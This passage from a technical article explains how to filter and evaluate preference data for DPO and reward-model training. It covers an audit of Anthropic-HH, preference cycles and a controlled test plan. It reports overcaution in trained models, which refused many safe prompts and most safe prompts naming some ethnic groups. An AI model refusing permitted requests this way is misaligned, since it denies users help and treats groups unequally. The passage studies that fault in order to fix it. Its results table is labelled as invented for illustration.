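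With a Llama model, this raised the length-adjusted win rate on one benchmark from 9.4% to 14.4% but lowered the win rate on Arena-Hard from 20.4% to 16.6%. The result also depended on the cutoff. With imitation on half of the pairs instead of a tenth, the length-adjusted win rate dropped to 3.8%.

Pairs with small reward differences may be weak training data without being harmful. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) found that they worked poorly in DPO, but no type of pair it tested made a model worse than its starting version.

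High loss alone is therefore a poor reason to delete a pair. If careful judges mostly confirm the flagged labels but need time to decide, the filter is finding hard pairs rather than wrong labels. The developer should keep those pairs and test whether to include them each time they train a new model. They may be more useful for training a separate reward model, which doesn't generate text and so avoids DPO's problem of falling response probabilities. In Qi and colleagues' reward-model tests, the hardest 10% of pairs beat a random 10% on all four datasets, by 1.3 to 4 percentage points.

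### Faults that correct labels don't fix

Some datasets would still teach the wrong behaviour if every label were right. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited Anthropic-HH and read about 4,200 of the conversations that raters had chosen as less harmful. They sorted them into three groups:

- **Acceptable (11.8%).** The model refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful.
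- **Unhelpful (44.5%).** The model misunderstood, repeated the question or produced nonsense.
- **Harmful (43.7%).** The model gave a harmful answer, but the alternative was worse.

Only one researcher judged each conversation, so the exact shares are uncertain. But the labels in the last two groups can be correct, and flipping a correct label would reward the worse answer.

The researchers then trained three small models with DPO to see how the data affected their behaviour. GPT-2 trained only on the helpfulness half refused almost no prompts. When trained on the full dataset, it refused 61% of unsafe prompts but also 34% of safe ones, and the word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its answers. It refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 30% of those with the word "young" and 20% of those with "older".

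The likely cause is the mix of prompts in the dataset. Some identity terms appear mostly in the harmlessness half, where raters had tried to provoke the model, so a model trained on the data can learn to associate the groups they name with danger. Removing every pair whose prompt contained an identity term reduced GPT-2's refusal rate on safe prompts to 23%, but its refusal rate on unsafe prompts also fell, to 49%. The same removal slightly raised Pythia's refusal rate on safe prompts.

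A developer can detect these faults by reading a sample of chosen responses and checking whether each is good enough to imitate, rather than whether it is better than the alternative. The developer can fix them by adding new data, such as well-written refusals and ordinary, harmless questions about the groups that now appear mainly in hostile prompts.

Combining different people's preferences can also produce majorities that no single set of rewards can match. Suppose three groups of equal size rank responses A, B and C in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, each majority requires a reward gap of log 2, or about 0.69. These gaps add up to 2.08, but they would have to add up to zero because a response can't score higher than itself.

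Every label in this example is honest, but no set of scores fits them all. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) prove in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that such cycles put a lower limit on a reward model's loss. Under mild assumptions, a more detailed embedding can increase the loss due to cycles, because it distinguishes all three responses where a crude one may treat two as identical and hide the conflict. A filter that removed enough labels to break the cycle would override one group's preferences. Training a separate reward model for each group would avoid the conflict.

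### A test plan

The main comparison needs three training sets: the original data, the filtered data, and the original data with the same number of examples removed at random. All three models should train for the same number of updates. In Qi and colleagues' results on Skywork, training on a random tenth of the data gave a higher win rate than training on the whole dataset (19.60 compared with 18.13), so an improvement over the original data doesn't prove that a filter removed the right examples.

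These invented results show why both the random control and a breakdown by topic are needed. Common topics make up 90% of the test set.

| Training data | All test pairs | Common topics | Rare topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.0% | 71.0% | 61.0% |
| Random removal | 70.4% | 71.4% | 61.4% |
| Filtered | 70.9% | 73.0% | 52.0% |

The filter seems to add 0.9 points, but random removal accounts for 0.4 of them, and accuracy on rare topics has fallen to near chance. With only 100 rare test pairs, each figure in the last column would have a margin of error of nearly ten points. The developer should test more rare pairs than a random sample would contain, then weight the results so that rare pairs count in proportion to their true share.

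Large differences between categories also occur in real experiments. A reward model that Qi and colleagues trained on the hardest tenth of Skywork scored 76% on a standard benchmark, compared with 78% for a model trained on the full dataset. It was 9 points better on difficult chat questions but 22 points worse on reasoning. Developers should break down results by rater group in the same way, using test pairs that people from each group have labelled.

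Each of the three versions needs several training runs with different random seeds. If accuracy typically varies by 0.4 points from run to run, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 0.6 points. With five runs of each version, the standard error falls to about 0.25, which is small enough to detect a gain of half a point with moderate confidence. Extra runs don't make up for a small test set, because every run is scored on the same test pairs.

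People should also review at least 100 removed examples, mixed with 100 that the filter kept, without knowing which are which. They should judge whether the original label is defensible, since asking for their own preference would count every difference in taste as an error. The developer can then compare error rates between the removed and kept examples and see which topics and raters lost the most correct labels.

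The people who review labels also need testing. When Chong and colleagues repeated an earlier check of label errors, they found that some crowd workers had spent too little time to read the texts. The researchers added a qualifying test, hidden questions with known answers and stricter recruitment. Agreement between workers, measured by Fleiss's kappa, rose from 0.13 to 0.46 on film reviews and from 0.01 to 0.56 on Amazon reviews. On 100 examples also judged by experts, the workers agreed with the experts on 72, up from 52.

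Test labels also need checking, and automatic cleaning is a poor substitute for human review. Chong and colleagues used their detector to correct the TweetNLP test labels, which came from workers' majority votes. The model's measured accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 88.5%, still well above its 82.0% accuracy on expert labels. Human reviewers should therefore check the test labels. When they disagree on a pair, their separate votes should be kept, because a single corrected label would count the minority preference as a mistake.
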